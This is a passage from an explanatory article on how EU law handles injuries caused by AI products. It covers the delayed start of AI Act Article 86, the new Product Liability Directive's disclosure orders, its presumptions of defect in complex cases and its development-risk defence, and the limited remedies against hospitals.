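Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the act and postponed its high-risk duties, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the annex. Article 86 depends on the rules that make those uses high-risk, so patients probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

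Neither of these rights entitles the insulin patient to compensation for an injury caused by a wrong dose. The patient would seek that under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. European law has made manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault since 1985. The new directive explicitly includes software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. If Matthias's lifts had injured someone, their manufacturer would therefore gain little in court by arguing that the lifts had changed their own settings.

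The patient would still have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, which is hard when nobody understands the model. Under the directive, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence if her claim is plausible, and must presume that the robot was defective if the maker doesn't comply. If she still faces excessive difficulty because the case is technically complex, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court must then presume what she couldn't prove, and the maker can try to rebut the presumption.

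Under the ordinary rules, a patient who can't show what went wrong inside a machine may lose her case. The new rules shift that risk to the maker, which may be unable to rebut the presumption against it if it can't explain its own model. Makers therefore have a financial reason to build models they can explain, or at least to install good recorders.

| Rule | Does it demand an explanation? | Does it shift the burden of proof for an injury? | Does it compensate without fault? |
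|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to information | Yes, for automated decisions with significant effects | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for listed high-risk uses | No | No |
| Product Liability Directive | No, but courts can order the maker to disclose evidence | Yes, in some technically complex cases | Yes, if the product is defective |

Lawmakers needed new rules, but the principles behind them are mostly old. Courts and public authorities have long had to give reasons for some decisions, and strict liability for products is four decades old. The presumption for complex cases applies the old idea that it is unfair for someone to lose a good claim because the other side holds all the evidence.

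In most EU countries, a maker can still escape liability if it proves that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect to anyone. Its own ignorance of the defect is not enough. A maker might argue that nobody could have found the one input among billions that produced a strange response, and the patient could reply that everyone knows learned models have such responses. Courts have yet to decide how the defence applies to such cases under the new directive.

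The directive also does little about hospitals. If the patient thinks her hospital monitored the robot badly, she will usually have to prove under her own country's law that it was careless. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier when AI is involved, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.
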